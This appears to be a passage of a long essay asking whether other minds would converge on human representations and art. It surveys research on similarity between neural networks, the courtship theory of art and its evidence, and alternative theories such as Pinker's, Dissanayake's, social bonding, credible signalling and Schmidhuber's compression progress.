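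Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an old puzzle from the philosophy of mind, the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity occurs for horses and also for cows seen in bad light, it could represent horses, with some mistakes, or it could correctly represent anything that is either a horse or a badly lit cow. Measures like CKA can't distinguish these, because two networks that make the same mistakes will match. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks come to match but considers the further claim, that they converge on reality, unmotivated. In the idealised proof, reality is a series of events, which isn't a representation that networks could converge on. Huh's team could answer that the networks converge on an accurate record of how often events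 occur together, but they would still have to show that this happens outside the idealised world.

### Likeness without learning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models, whose connections still had random strengths, were more alike than trained ones. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Neighbour overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. If learning about the world makes networks alike, the untrained models should presumably have been less alike.

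Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design, as the number-sensitive units in untrained networks did. But this is only limited evidence against the hypothesis, because untrained models may be alike because they all respond to superficial features of a text, such as its length. Trained models could then resemble each other less overall and still represent meaning more similarly. The figures also lack Gröger's correction. The choice of layers probably matters a great deal too, since 0.612 is well below the 0.83 to 0.90 that the same paper reports for trained models in other comparisons.

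Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. That is possible, but the later layers also prepare the model's next word, and these models use different vocabularies. Two models could therefore reason in the same way and still differ in their later layers.

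Their results for mathematics are the most relevant to other minds. In school mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them got right (a CKA of 0.89) than on those that most got wrong (0.76). In the other subjects, they were more alike on the problems that most got wrong. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test, but it fits the small networks that all used circles to add.

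### People took the pictures and wrote the captions

Even if Huh and his colleagues are right on every one of these measurement questions, they have shown only that networks trained on human pictures and human writing become alike. People chose what to photograph and what to say about it. Someone captioning a photo of a bridge will usually name the bridge and leave out the clouds and the temperature of the stone. A vision network and a language model may both group bridges together because bridges are a natural group, or because people who build and use bridges treat them as one, in which case the similarity is copied from people.

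For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and compared the result with the arrangement language models learn from text. Both arrangements were close to the way people perceive colours. This is impressive for language models, which have never seen red. But people with human eyes wrote the text, and engineers built cameras to record red, green and blue light because human eyes have three kinds of colour-sensitive cells. Bees see ultraviolet, and a network trained on a bee's view of a meadow might arrange colours quite differently.

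Huh and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also restrict their argument to systems that are good at many tasks, because a specialised system might do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality.

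Some of the similarity is harder to explain as copying. Vision networks trained on different sets of pictures usually develop early units that respond to edges at particular angles, and many mammals have brain cells that do the same. Objects have edges regardless of who photographs them, so a mind that sensed light and had to tell objects apart would have a good reason to detect edges, though detecting edges is far short of sharing our concepts.

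### Comparisons with brains and with models that learn from actions

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared artificial networks, mostly language models, with scans of human brains. In most of them, people in a scanner read text, listened to recordings or watched videos, and a model received the same material. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the brain activity from the model's activity, and scored the model by how well the predictions matched the scans.

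Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, but larger models also give the formula more numbers to work with. When Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic hypothesis. But because the formula can use whichever parts of a model improve its predictions, a good match shows only that the model contains some of the same information as the brain. The model may organise that information differently.

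These comparisons can't rule out copying, because the models learned language from text that people wrote. Daniel Yamins and colleagues made a somewhat better comparison in 2014. They found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, which hadn't learned to see from human photographs. But people chose the images and categories that the networks learned from, and monkeys and humans inherited much of their visual systems from common ancestors.

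A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen after a given action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and moving a rope. In each model, an existing vision network, which the researchers left unchanged, turned the scene into numbers, and a new network learned to predict how those numbers would change. The vision networks had learned in different ways, some from photographs alone and one from photographs with captions.

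As training went on, most of the predicting networks shared more neighbours with the one the team used as a reference. This overlap usually fell at the start of training and then rose again, so it wasn't simply carried over from a similarity between the vision networks. Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predicting network to the second half of another, with a small adapter between them. In the maze, one combination succeeded 90% of the time, though both of the original models had always succeeded. In a harder task, some combinations almost never succeeded.

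World models built on ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed different from the rest. They also performed worst on four of the five tasks, so a supporter of the hypothesis could say they hadn't learned enough about the world to converge. Li's team thinks the difference in design is a more likely cause, and found that similarity between models didn't closely follow performance on the tasks.

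Copying is less of a problem for this work than for the comparison of pictures with captions, because the predicting networks learned from the results of actions. It is still a problem, because every world model received its visual input through a network already trained on human photographs. A better test would train each network from scratch and give some of them senses unlike ours, such as sonar. Those networks could form the same representations only of properties that each of them can detect. Huh and colleagues make the same point about touch, which can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

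## Art as courtship display: the theory and its tests

Two minds could represent the world in exactly the same way and still differ in whether they make art. Knowing why humans started making art helps predict whether another mind would. One theory is that art began as a way to attract mates, so a reasoner that has never had mates might not make any. Scott Alexander assumed something like this, but biologists and psychologists have been arguing about it since 1871.

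### From Darwin to Miller

In 1860 Charles Darwin told a friend that the sight of a peacock's feather made him sick. The peacock's tail seems to make survival harder, so natural selection should have got rid of it. He developed his answer, sexual selection, in *The Descent of Man* (1871). A peacock that attracts many females can leave more chicks than a drab one that lives longer. Darwin thought that people also decorate themselves to look attractive. He believed that our ancestors first acquired music "for the sake of charming the opposite sex" (Mendoza Straffon 2014, *Art in the Making*).

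Most biologists of the time rejected the idea. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought males grew ornaments because they had energy to spare. Mate choice became a major subject in biology only in the last decades of the twentieth century. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller then applied it to people in *The Mating Mind* (2000), arguing that art, music, humour and much of language evolved because our ancestors preferred mates who were good at them.

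Miller turned to mate choice because art takes time, energy and materials, and he thinks nobody has credibly explained how it helps people survive. He also takes the fact that every society has art and that people enjoy it as signs of an adaptation. These signs are weak, because a by-product can also be universal and enjoyable. Even if art is an adaptation, it might have helped people in other ways, such as by holding groups together.

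In Miller's theory, a work of art is evidence about the person who made it. In *Aesthetic fitness* (Miller, 2001), he suggests we find something beautiful when only a healthy, clever and skilled person with time to spare could have made it. An even pattern around a pot is hard to paint by hand, but anyone can spot a mistake in it. A realistic portrait is also hard to make and easy to judge. This could explain why so many cultures have admired regular patterns and good likenesses, and why artists began to care less about likeness after the invention of photography. The theory is less able to explain why we find a lullaby beautiful when anyone can sing it.

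Miller also expects people to differ a lot in artistic ability, because if everyone painted equally well, a potential mate couldn't use paintings to choose between painters. By contrast, nearly everyone has working eyes, because natural selection has removed most of the bad ones. People do differ in artistic ability, but they also differ in chess ability, which surely didn't evolve for courtship, so the variation alone doesn't show that artistic ability did.

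In *The Art Instinct* (2009), the philosopher Denis Dutton built on Miller's argument. He agreed that art advertises intelligence and may have evolved through courtship, but thought it now works mainly as a display of social status.

### Is beauty arbitrary?

Miller assumes our taste in art leads us to good mates. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described how a taste can spread even if it doesn't lead to better mates. Suppose some peahens happen to like slightly longer tails. Their chicks tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers. Each time a peahen chooses a long-tailed male, she therefore helps to spread the preference as well as the tail. Long tails become an even bigger advantage in the next generation, and tails get longer over the generations until they make survival too difficult. Biologists call this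 runaway selection. It doesn't require long-tailed males to be any healthier, and if the first peahens had preferred short tails, the same process could have made tails shorter.

The ornithologist Richard Prum defends this view of beauty in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017). He thinks biologists should assume that an ornament is merely popular until someone shows that it carries useful information. In a passage that Mendoza Straffon quotes, Prum says researchers must show that females with different preferences differ in their own survival, or in how many offspring they have and how well those survive. Showing that choosing a mate is risky or tiring for females isn't enough.

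Miller once thought that runaway selection had driven the growth of the human brain. He gave up this idea because the standard version, in which females choose and males display, should have made men much more intelligent and creative than women. But men and women have about the same mental abilities and perceive melody and rhythm about equally well. Miller now thinks that both sexes displayed and chose mates.

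Miller still gives chance a large role. In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, he explains that an ornament may catch on because of a quirk in how a species sees or hears, and that small differences at the start can lead to very different results. He concludes that sexual selection rarely happens the same way twice, whereas natural selection often produces the same efficient solution to the same practical problem. If he is right, aliens would probably share our art much less than our arithmetic, even if they also used displays to attract mates.

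If beauty is a sign of skill, we could predict a little more about alien art, because each species should admire what its own members find difficult, though that depends on their bodies. Spiders spin regular webs by instinct, so intelligent spiders might not be impressed by an even pattern. They might admire some feat of web-building that a human visitor wouldn't notice.

### Bowerbirds

The bowerbirds of Australia and New Guinea are the best example of another species making something like art. A male builds a structure of twigs, called a bower, and decorates it with berries, shells and flowers, replacing the flowers when they fade. Some species sort the decorations by colour. The golden bowerbird is about 23 centimetres long, but its bower can be nearly three metres high. Females inspect several bowers, mate with the builder they prefer, and raise the chicks alone in a nest they build elsewhere.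 According to Miller, a successful builder can mate with up to ten females in a day, while a bad one attracts none.

Miller also cites a 2001 study in which Joah Madden compared ten species of bowerbird with four similar species that don't build bowers. Species with more complex bowers had larger brains for their body size, with a correlation of about 0.80. Miller suggests that courtship enlarged bowerbird brains much as it enlarged ours. That is possible, but larger brains may instead have allowed birds to build more complex bowers. The 14 species are also close relatives, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated species would.

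Females may not learn anything about a male's genes from his bower. In 2004 Madden and Andrew Balmford argued that females may like certain decorations because their eyes evolved to find fruit. If so, males are exploiting an existing preference, and bowerbirds are a better example of accidental taste than of advertising. Mendoza Straffon adds that captive males build bowers even if they have never seen another bowerbird, while human children have to learn art from other people. Learning may play some part in bower-building too, since young males practise for several years before they build a good one.

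Like bowerbirds, some fish build something elaborate for courtship. Off southern Japan, small male pufferfish spend about a week carving a circle of ridges in the sand with their fins, roughly two metres across. Females choose among the circles and lay their eggs in the middle. The common ancestors of people, birds and fish lived hundreds of millions of years ago and presumably didn't make anything similar, so animals have developed such displays independently. But this convergence is limited, because all these animals reproduce sexually, and most others that do so display only with their bodies or voices.

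It is also hard to know whether a bowerbird enjoys its bower. Darwin thought the birds must get some pleasure from seeing their decorations. The art scholar Yrjö Hirn replied in 1900 that they might just be attracted to shiny objects, as magpies are.

### When does a display pay?

A display is a costly signal if others believe it because those who lack the advertised quality would lose more than they gained by making it. Suppose some makers are capable and others are poor, and choosers want a capable one but can't tell which makers are capable. Being chosen is worth 6 to either kind of maker. A display of size s uses s of a capable maker's resources but 3s of a poor one's, because the poor maker works slowly and spoils more material. If chosen, a capable maker gains 6 − s overall and a poor one gains 6 − 3s.

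| Size of display | Capable maker's gain | Poor maker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | −9 |
| 7 | −1 | −15 |

If choosers accept a display of size 1, both kinds of maker will produce one, so choosers can't use it to tell them apart. If choosers insist on a size between 2 and 6, such as 3, capable makers still gain from displaying, but poor makers do better by making nothing. Above size 6, neither kind gains from making a display.

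The display is informative only because its cost differs between the two makers. If a poor maker could also produce it at a cost of s, no size would be worthwhile for one maker but not the other. Photography had roughly this effect on likenesses, because it let people who couldn't draw produce an accurate portrait. Artists could still show their skill in other ways.

Miller says most sexual ornaments need waste to stay reliable, but the display in this example doesn't. If a capable maker gave up nothing to produce it and a poor one still gave up 3s, any size above 2 would be just as convincing. All that matters is that a poor maker would lose by copying it. Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó made a more general version of this criticism in 2020. So a mind that found art effortless could still use it to impress others, as long as its rivals found it hard.

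If being chosen is worth nothing, a display leaves a capable maker with −s and a poor one with −3s, so neither should display. Displays are also pointless if choosers can see quality directly. A capable maker then gets 6 without a display and only 6 − s with one, while a poor maker won't be chosen either way.

A reasoner without mates or rivals, such as the solitary ocean in Lem's *Solaris*, would therefore have no reason to make art as a display. It might make art for other reasons, but the courtship theory gives no grounds to expect it. However, the 6 could come from an alliance, a job or a place in a crew instead of from mating. Members of a species that reproduced by splitting in two might still need to impress partners who couldn't judge their abilities directly. Those partners would probably ask for evidence of the ability they needed, though, so a crew looking for a navigator would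 want a demonstration of navigation rather than a poem.

Nick Bostrom considers whether such displays would last in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future in which people have copied their minds onto computers and the copies compete for resources. Our liking for art, jokes and dancing helped our ancestors, but he sees no guarantee that it would help these minds. The most successful ones might do nothing but dull work. We might hope that art would survive as a way of showing off, and Bostrom doesn't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubt:

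- Many showy displays in nature have to do with sexual selection, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates.
- Advanced minds might have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than expensive watches, and in future an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly.
- The displays that survived might not be worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth. Bostrom wonders whether future displays would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

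The first reason leaves out displays unrelated to mating, and Bostrom himself mentions countries that compete for prestige by sending people to the Moon. The second depends on how easily an auditor could read a mind. Researchers have full access to the artificial networks they study but still disagree about what those networks represent. But an auditor could also set a test, which would take less effort than judging a symphony and probably be more accurate.

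### Do artists have more partners or more children?

If art evolved to attract mates, artists might still be more successful at attracting them. Nettle and Clegg (2006) tested this with 425 British men and women. They recruited participants through a small-town newsletter and mailing lists for creative people, according to Scientific American's *Creativity Linked to Sexual Success and Schizophrenia*. Participants reported how much poetry and visual art they produced and how many sexual partners they had had since they were 18. Professional artists and poets averaged between four and ten partners, while people who did no creative work averaged three, according to ScienceBlog's *creativity determines sexual success*.

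The study was mainly about schizotypy, a group of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. People who scored higher on two of these traits tended to have more partners. For one of the two, Nettle and Clegg found that creative activity accounted for the link, which is consistent with people with the trait making more art and the art attracting partners. The data can't show directly that the art attracted partners, because people who feel free to become artists may also feel free to have more partners.

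BioEd Online's *write poems get lucky* reports an objection by the evolutionary psychologist Charles Crawford. Having more partners can greatly increase the number of children a man has, but pregnancy limits this effect for women. He was therefore surprised that male artists did no better than female ones. Miller could answer that he expects both sexes to display. But the study counted partners rather than descendants, which are what evolution depends on.

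Miriam Mosing and colleagues looked at both in a much larger group, 11,543 Swedish twins. They tested musical ability through pitch, melody and rhythm, and asked about musical achievements. *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2025) reports that musical ability had no significant link with mating success. The one positive result was a correlation of 0.09 between men's musical achievements and their number of children, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how many children they had. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the team also found that musical skill is associated with general mental ability. A potential mate could therefore learn something useful from a person's musical skill, but the musicians in this study didn't seem to benefit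 from it.

*How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* warns against rejecting the theory on this evidence. Most of the measures in the twin study came from surveys made for other purposes, so they matched Darwin's idea only loosely. Birth control is another problem, because an attractive musician in modern Sweden can have many partners and no children.

To avoid that problem, researchers can study places where people do less to limit family size. Sorokowski and colleagues studied the Asmat and Kamoro, two related peoples of Papua famous for their woodcarving. Only men carve, and any man who wants to can learn. The team interviewed 231 men, including 101 carvers. Carvers had an average of 4.45 children, and the other men had 3.64. After adjusting for age, the researchers found a small but statistically significant link between carving and number of children (β = 0.134,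 p = 0.023).

The team had also tested the men's creativity by asking them to think of uses for a stone, tested their coordination by having them place pegs in a board, and measured their conscientiousness with a questionnaire. When the researchers also controlled for these three traits, the link between carving and children disappeared (β = −0.034, p = 0.590).

One explanation is that hard-working, inventive and skilful men are more likely to become carvers and also tend to have larger families, in which case carving itself makes no difference. But carving might also strengthen these traits, and Sorokowski and colleagues say that interviews at a single point in time can't show which comes first. Miller could add that carving is supposed to advertise exactly these traits. But if families relied on carvings to judge men, a carver should have more children than an equally inventive and hard-working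 man who doesn't carve. The study found no sign of this, perhaps because people in a small village can see who works hard without looking at carvings.

Other experiments measure attraction directly. Mark Prokosch and colleagues filmed 15 men doing various tasks and showed the videos to 204 women. *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms* reports that the women preferred men who were more intelligent and more creative. In an experiment described in *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction*, men and women looked at faces of the opposite sex while listening to musical improvisations. Better playing generally made the faces more attractive, but the faces themselves mattered much more. Women were also apparently more willing to accept an online friend request from a man who was holding a guitar in his photo (*Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities*).

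These experiments give reasonably good evidence that artistic skill can make someone more attractive. But a good job can do the same, so this doesn't show that art evolved for courtship. The theory also predicts that women should pay more attention to art around ovulation, when good genes would matter most. Martie Haselton and Miller reported something like this in 2006, but later and larger studies have failed to confirm many of the effects that researchers once attributed to the menstrual cycle.

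### Good genes or good prospects?

Even if people choose mates partly for their art, they may not be choosing them for their genes. *The Peacock Fallacy* (Mendoza Straffon, 2021) argues that people mostly look for more immediate benefits, such as food, protection and help with children. For example, good hunters often father more children than other men, but their children don't seem especially likely to survive, so women may be choosing these men for their status and the meat they provide. Even the peacock may be a poor example of mate choice based on display. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues found in 2008 that peacocks with more elaborate tails didn't mate more often, although earlier research had found that they did.

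Mendoza Straffon thinks art is a signal of status. She takes this idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1899 that rich people spend money on useless things to show that they can afford to. She cites a 2011 study by Helen Clegg and colleagues in which the artists with more mating success were the professionally successful ones, not necessarily the most creative. Success and creativity are hard to separate, since talent helps people succeed. Her account makes art less dependent on sex than Miller's does, because any society where individuals compete for status could have art of this kind.

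### Arranged marriages and secret flutes

Miller's theory requires people to have had some choice of mate, but in many societies they have had very little. Traditions of Conflict's *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art* cites Menelaos Apostolou, who surveyed 190 hunter-gatherer societies and found that parents and close relatives usually arranged marriages and controlled daughters more tightly than sons. In a similar sample, girls first married at about 14 on average and men at about 21.

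Miller replies that arranged marriages can still produce sexual selection if parents consistently prefer the same qualities. That is true, but Apostolou found that parents care more about hard work and a good family than about looks. They might value a carver's patience, but they would have less reason to care whether his songs were moving. Miller also thinks that our ancestors had several partners over a lifetime, some of them outside marriage, so the first marriage may not have been the only relationship that affected sexual selection.

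Some societies hide their art from women. Near the Uaupés River in the Amazon, Wallace found that men played sacred pipes and trumpets that no woman was allowed to see. If people suspected a woman had seen the instruments, they killed her. In parts of Australia, old men made coloured drawings on the ground for secret ceremonies and killed outsiders who came across them. Traditions of Conflict argues that this art helps old men control the young and gain status, but it can't attract women who never see it. It could still impress men who arranged their daughters' marriages, though that would be a different theory from Miller's. These customs might also have begun long after art did.

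Among the Agta of the Philippines, good storytellers have more children. Agta marriages are usually arranged, so Daniel Smith and colleagues looked for an explanation other than attracting mates. About 70% of the stories they collected were about how people should behave towards one another. The Agta preferred to live with good storytellers and gave them more gifts in an experimental game. Storytellers may therefore have larger families because their neighbours help them. This is perhaps the best evidence that art can help a person have more children without attracting mates.

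Women also make a great deal of art. Among the Huichol of Mexico, for example, women do the weaving, and some of their designs have religious meaning. This fits Miller's theory, since he thinks both sexes display. Men have produced most of the public art in farming and industrial societies, which Miller counts as further support. But childcare and custom could easily explain that difference, because they have often kept women's work at home.

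In *Art in the Making*, Mendoza Straffon objects to the courtship theory because children start drawing at about two and people still make art when they are too old to have children. If art were a sexual trait like a beard, it should appear at puberty. But when a skill takes years to learn, practice has to start early, as it does in young bowerbirds.

She also tested the theory against archaeology. If women chose men for their genes, she reasoned, they could be choosier when food was plentiful and many men were healthy enough to display well, so art should have flourished in good times. If women needed help with food, they should have been choosier in hard times, and art should have flourished then. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people made shell beads about 75,000 years ago, when they could get food from both the forest and the sea. Art in the region seems to decline after 70,000 years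 ago, when conditions may have worsened. In Europe, pictures and figurines were fairly rare while the climate was deteriorating before the peak of the last ice age. They became common later, when it was still cold but large game was plentiful.

Mendoza Straffon concluded that this pattern fits Miller's theory better than the alternative, although she rejects the theory and calls the data sketchy. She thinks changes in population explain the pattern better. When there is more food, there are more people and they have more time to make things, so most theories of art would predict the same pattern.

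### Why people make art now

Miller accepts that artists are usually thinking about their work, not about sex. He thinks people make art for all kinds of reasons, including money and religious devotion, and he rejects Freud's view that hidden sexual desire drives them. In his view, the peacock doesn't need to know what its tail is for. Similarly, we like sweet food because fruit helped our ancestors survive, but we don't eat cake to avoid starvation.

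This makes the theory difficult to test on living people. Even if today's musicians have no more children than anyone else, music might still have helped their ancestors find mates. And if artists do have more partners, that might be because modern societies admire them. The studies in Papua and among the Agta come closer to the conditions in which art evolved, but they too are studies of modern people, and some Asmat and Kamoro carvers sell their work to tourists.

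Another kind of mind might make art without the human motive. A reasoner that made art only to win partners or customers would stop once there was nobody to impress, but people often carry on. Someone alone on a desert island might decorate a cup or make up a song, even though a display with no audience takes effort and brings no benefit.

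## Other explanations of art and what they imply for other makers

Courtship is a poor explanation for why a woman alone on a desert island would decorate a cup. Other theories suggest different reasons, and they lead to different guesses about which minds would make art. Most of these theories are mainly about music.

### Cheesecake for the ears

The psychologist Steven Pinker suspects that music has no evolutionary purpose. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he called it "auditory cheesecake". A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors, and a baker can put more of both into a cake than they found in the wild. Pinker thinks musicians similarly concentrate sounds that our brains already respond to for other reasons, such as emotional tones of voice.

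Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, give six reasons to doubt that music is only a by-product:

- Birds, whales and insects evolved complex songs separately, so natural selection can produce something like music.
- Every human society has music.
- Music has an elaborate structure, a little like grammar.
- Newborn babies already respond to rhythm and melody.
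- Parts of the brain respond specifically to music, and some people are tone-deaf.
- The oldest known flutes date from at least 40,000 years ago.

Mehr's team admits that none of these kinds of evidence is enough alone. A by-product could be universal, and it could also have a specialised brain area. Practised readers have an area that responds specifically to written words, and some people have trouble only with reading, but writing is far too recent for our brains to have evolved for it. The evidence from newborns is harder to explain away, though babies can hear before birth.

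If Pinker is right, aliens with different ears and voices would have no reason to like our music, but they might well have an equivalent of their own. Any creature with evolved pleasures and the skill to trigger them directly could make things that had no other use. A species that hunted by smell might compose with scents. It would make art, perhaps from the same motive as humans, but people would find nothing familiar in the works.

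### Making special

The scholar Ellen Dissanayake treats art as a behavior rather than a set of objects. In *What Is Art For?* (1988) and later books, she argues that all the arts involve "making special", which means treating something ordinary so that it stands out, as poets do with speech and dancers do with movement. She traces the habit to the way mothers play with babies. Mothers simplify, repeat and exaggerate their words and expressions, and tease the baby's expectations, as in peekaboo. In her account, this play strengthened the bond between mother and baby, which helped babies survive because they are helpless for so long. Adults then used the same techniques in ceremonies, which calmed and united them when they faced something important that they couldn't control, such as an illness or a bad harvest.

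The theory fits the way people lavish art on weddings, funerals and harvests. Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that anxiety prompts ritual. Martin Lang and colleagues reported in 2015 that volunteers who were nervous about giving a speech made more repetitive movements while cleaning an object. But making special is a very broad category that includes laying the table nicely for guests, and it doesn't obviously include a doodle in the margin of a notebook.

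### Choirs, armies and lullabies

Monkeys and apes keep up their friendships by grooming, which they can do with only one partner at a time. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argued that this takes too long once a group has more than about 20 members. Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021), in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, think music helped our ancestors bond with many people at once. They point out that the most common features of music suit a group. Someone singing alone doesn't need these features, but a steady beat lets everyone in a group anticipate the next sound, fixed notes let their voices match, and repetition makes a song easy to join.

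Savage's team suggests that people may have invented simple forms of music, which then gave an advantage to anyone with musical ability, much as dairy farming gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk. The team doesn't claim that music began as an adaptation.

Experiments support at least part of this. Young children were more willing to share after a musical game than after a similar game without music, and adults in singing classes felt close to their classmates sooner than adults in other classes. People who move in time with others also tend to become more helpful towards them. But reviews of these studies haven't settled how much of the effect comes from music or a steady beat and how much from doing anything together.

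Mehr and his colleagues reply that a behaviour can have an effect without having evolved to produce it. Stroking a dog makes people less anxious, but nobody thinks that stroking dogs evolved for that reason. They also argue that a person who joined in the singing without becoming more generous could take her neighbours' help and give nothing back, so natural selection should favour free-riders like her. And there are simpler ways to coordinate a group, such as the cox shouting "row!" in a rowing race. Savage's team can answer the free-rider objection, since a person who bonds with nobody also loses allies.

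Mehr's group prefers to think of music as a signal to listeners who have reason to be doubtful. In the first of the two cases they describe, a group performs for other groups. Dancing or drumming well together takes a lot of practice, so a good performance is evidence that the performers have cooperated for a long time and would make strong allies or dangerous enemies. Something similar happens in magpie-larks, Australian birds that sing duets to defend their territory. Pairs that have been together longer coordinate better, and resident males sang more in response to recordings of well-coordinated duets than to recordings of poorly coordinated ones. The evidence from people is weaker. Listeners judged musicians to be a better coalition when the instruments were in time than when they were consistently out of time, but music with its parts scrambled did not score clearly worse than music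 in time, which the theory does not easily explain.

The second case is the lullaby. A baby benefits from a parent's attention but can't easily tell whether it has it, because a parent holding the baby may be thinking about something else. Singing is better evidence of attention, because a parent who is singing can't also be chatting to a friend, and she has to watch the baby to adjust the song to its mood.

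Mehr's team supports this with evidence from two genetic disorders. A mother's genes are as likely to be in a child's siblings as in the child, but the father's may not be, because the siblings may have different fathers. Genes from the father should therefore push a child to demand more from its mother, and genes from the mother should push it to demand less. In Angelman syndrome, some of the mother's genes don't work, and babies demand more care. In Prader-Willi syndrome, some of the father's genes don't work, and babies demand less. Music relaxes people with Angelman syndrome less than usual and people with Prader-Willi syndrome more than usual, as expected if a song satisfies a child's demand for attention. But both disorders also affect sleep, appetite and learning, so the link with music could be a side effect of those changes.

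In the commentary *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)*, Fritz (2021) objects that the bonding theory is so broad that it will be hard to test. The theory does exclude a few things. Savage and colleagues say they would count it as evidence against the theory if solitary reptiles or shoaling fish turned out to share features of human musicality. They also expect such features to evolve independently in other species with complex social lives, though they allow that some species hold large groups together without these features, as ants and bees do with chemicals.

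| Theory | What art does | Which other minds would make it |
|---|---|---|
| By-product (Pinker) | Sets off pleasures that evolved for other reasons | Any with such pleasures and the skill to exploit them |
| Making special (Dissanayake) | Calms and unites people when much is at stake | Those that raise helpless young and face dangers they can't control |
| Social bonding (Savage) | Strengthens ties among many individuals at once | Those that live in large groups and know one another individually |
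| Credible signalling (Mehr) | Convinces doubtful listeners that a group is united or a parent attentive | Those with allies, rivals or young who can't check such things directly |

A mind that lived alone could make art only under Pinker's theory, and then only if it had pleasures for art to set off.

### Songs from around the world

A larger team led by Samuel Mehr had already examined how much music varies, in *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019). They searched anthropologists' accounts of 315 societies and found music in all of them. They then used nearly 5,000 descriptions of singing from 60 societies to test 20 guesses about when people sing, for example while dancing, healing the sick or looking after babies. Anthropologists write about some subjects more than others, so the team checked whether each subject came up more often in passages about song than elsewhere. They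 did this in two ways, using the subject codes librarians gave the texts and searching for keywords. Both methods supported 14 of the 20 guesses, and one method supported the other six.

Savage and colleagues think all 20 occasions relate to social bonding. That seems too broad, since the list includes work and entertainment. The guess that directly mentioned group bonding was one of the six that only one method supported, though the available subject code matched it poorly.

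The team also collected recordings of 118 songs from 86 societies, each a dance song, lullaby, healing song or love song. Almost 30,000 people listened to extracts online and guessed the type. They were right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Listeners did worst with love songs, which is weak evidence against the courtship theory.

People can therefore recognise something of what a song is for even when it comes from a society they know nothing about. But all the singers and listeners were human, and music differs even among humans. *Musicality in human vocal communication* gives the example of the Igbo word *nkwa*, which covers dancing as well as singing and playing instruments. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* notes that how much people prefer smooth chords to harsh ones varies between cultures. The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon like both equally.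 In *The Exceptions and the Rules in Global Musical Diversity*, Passmore and Savage (2023) searched almost 6,000 songs from more than 1,000 societies for the most unusual ones, to balance the usual search for what songs have in common. If people with the same kind of ears differ over which chords are pleasant, we shouldn't expect aliens to like our harmonies, even if they sing to their young.

### The reward for finding a pattern

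These theories all depend on how a species lives or what it already enjoys. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) offers a more general theory, which is probably the strongest argument that art is convergent. He thinks people enjoy art because they enjoy learning to describe their experience more briefly.

Any regularity in what we observe lets us record it in fewer bits, the ones and zeros that computers use. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity doesn't need to write down the position of a falling apple at every moment, because she can calculate most of it. Schmidhuber proposes that a curious mind gets a reward each time it learns to shorten its records in this way:

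**reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning**

The mind must measure both amounts on the same data. Otherwise, it could earn a reward simply by looking at something easier.

An observer who sees no pattern in a row of 1,000 black and white tiles needs 1,000 bits to record it, one for each tile. If she then notices that in every group of ten tiles the last three repeat the first three, she needs only seven bits for each group, or 700 in all, ignoring the few it takes to state the rule. Her reward is the 300 bits she saves. If someone had chosen the colours by tossing a coin, she would need 1,000 bits however long she looked, and her reward would be zero. It would also be zero for a row she already knew to be all black, because she would have nothing left to learn. Once she has fully learned the rule about groups of ten, the first row gives her no further reward either.

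In Schmidhuber's terms, something is beautiful to an observer if she can describe it briefly, and interesting while her description is still getting shorter. He uses this to explain why we want to hear a song that is new but that we can learn, rather than the same song ten times in a row or one with a completely strange rhythm and harmony, and why Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied how it works. Artists and scientists get the same reward for discovering a pattern as a viewer gets for noticing it. The scientist has to state her discovery exactly, while someone looking at a painting may feel that things fit together without being able to say why.

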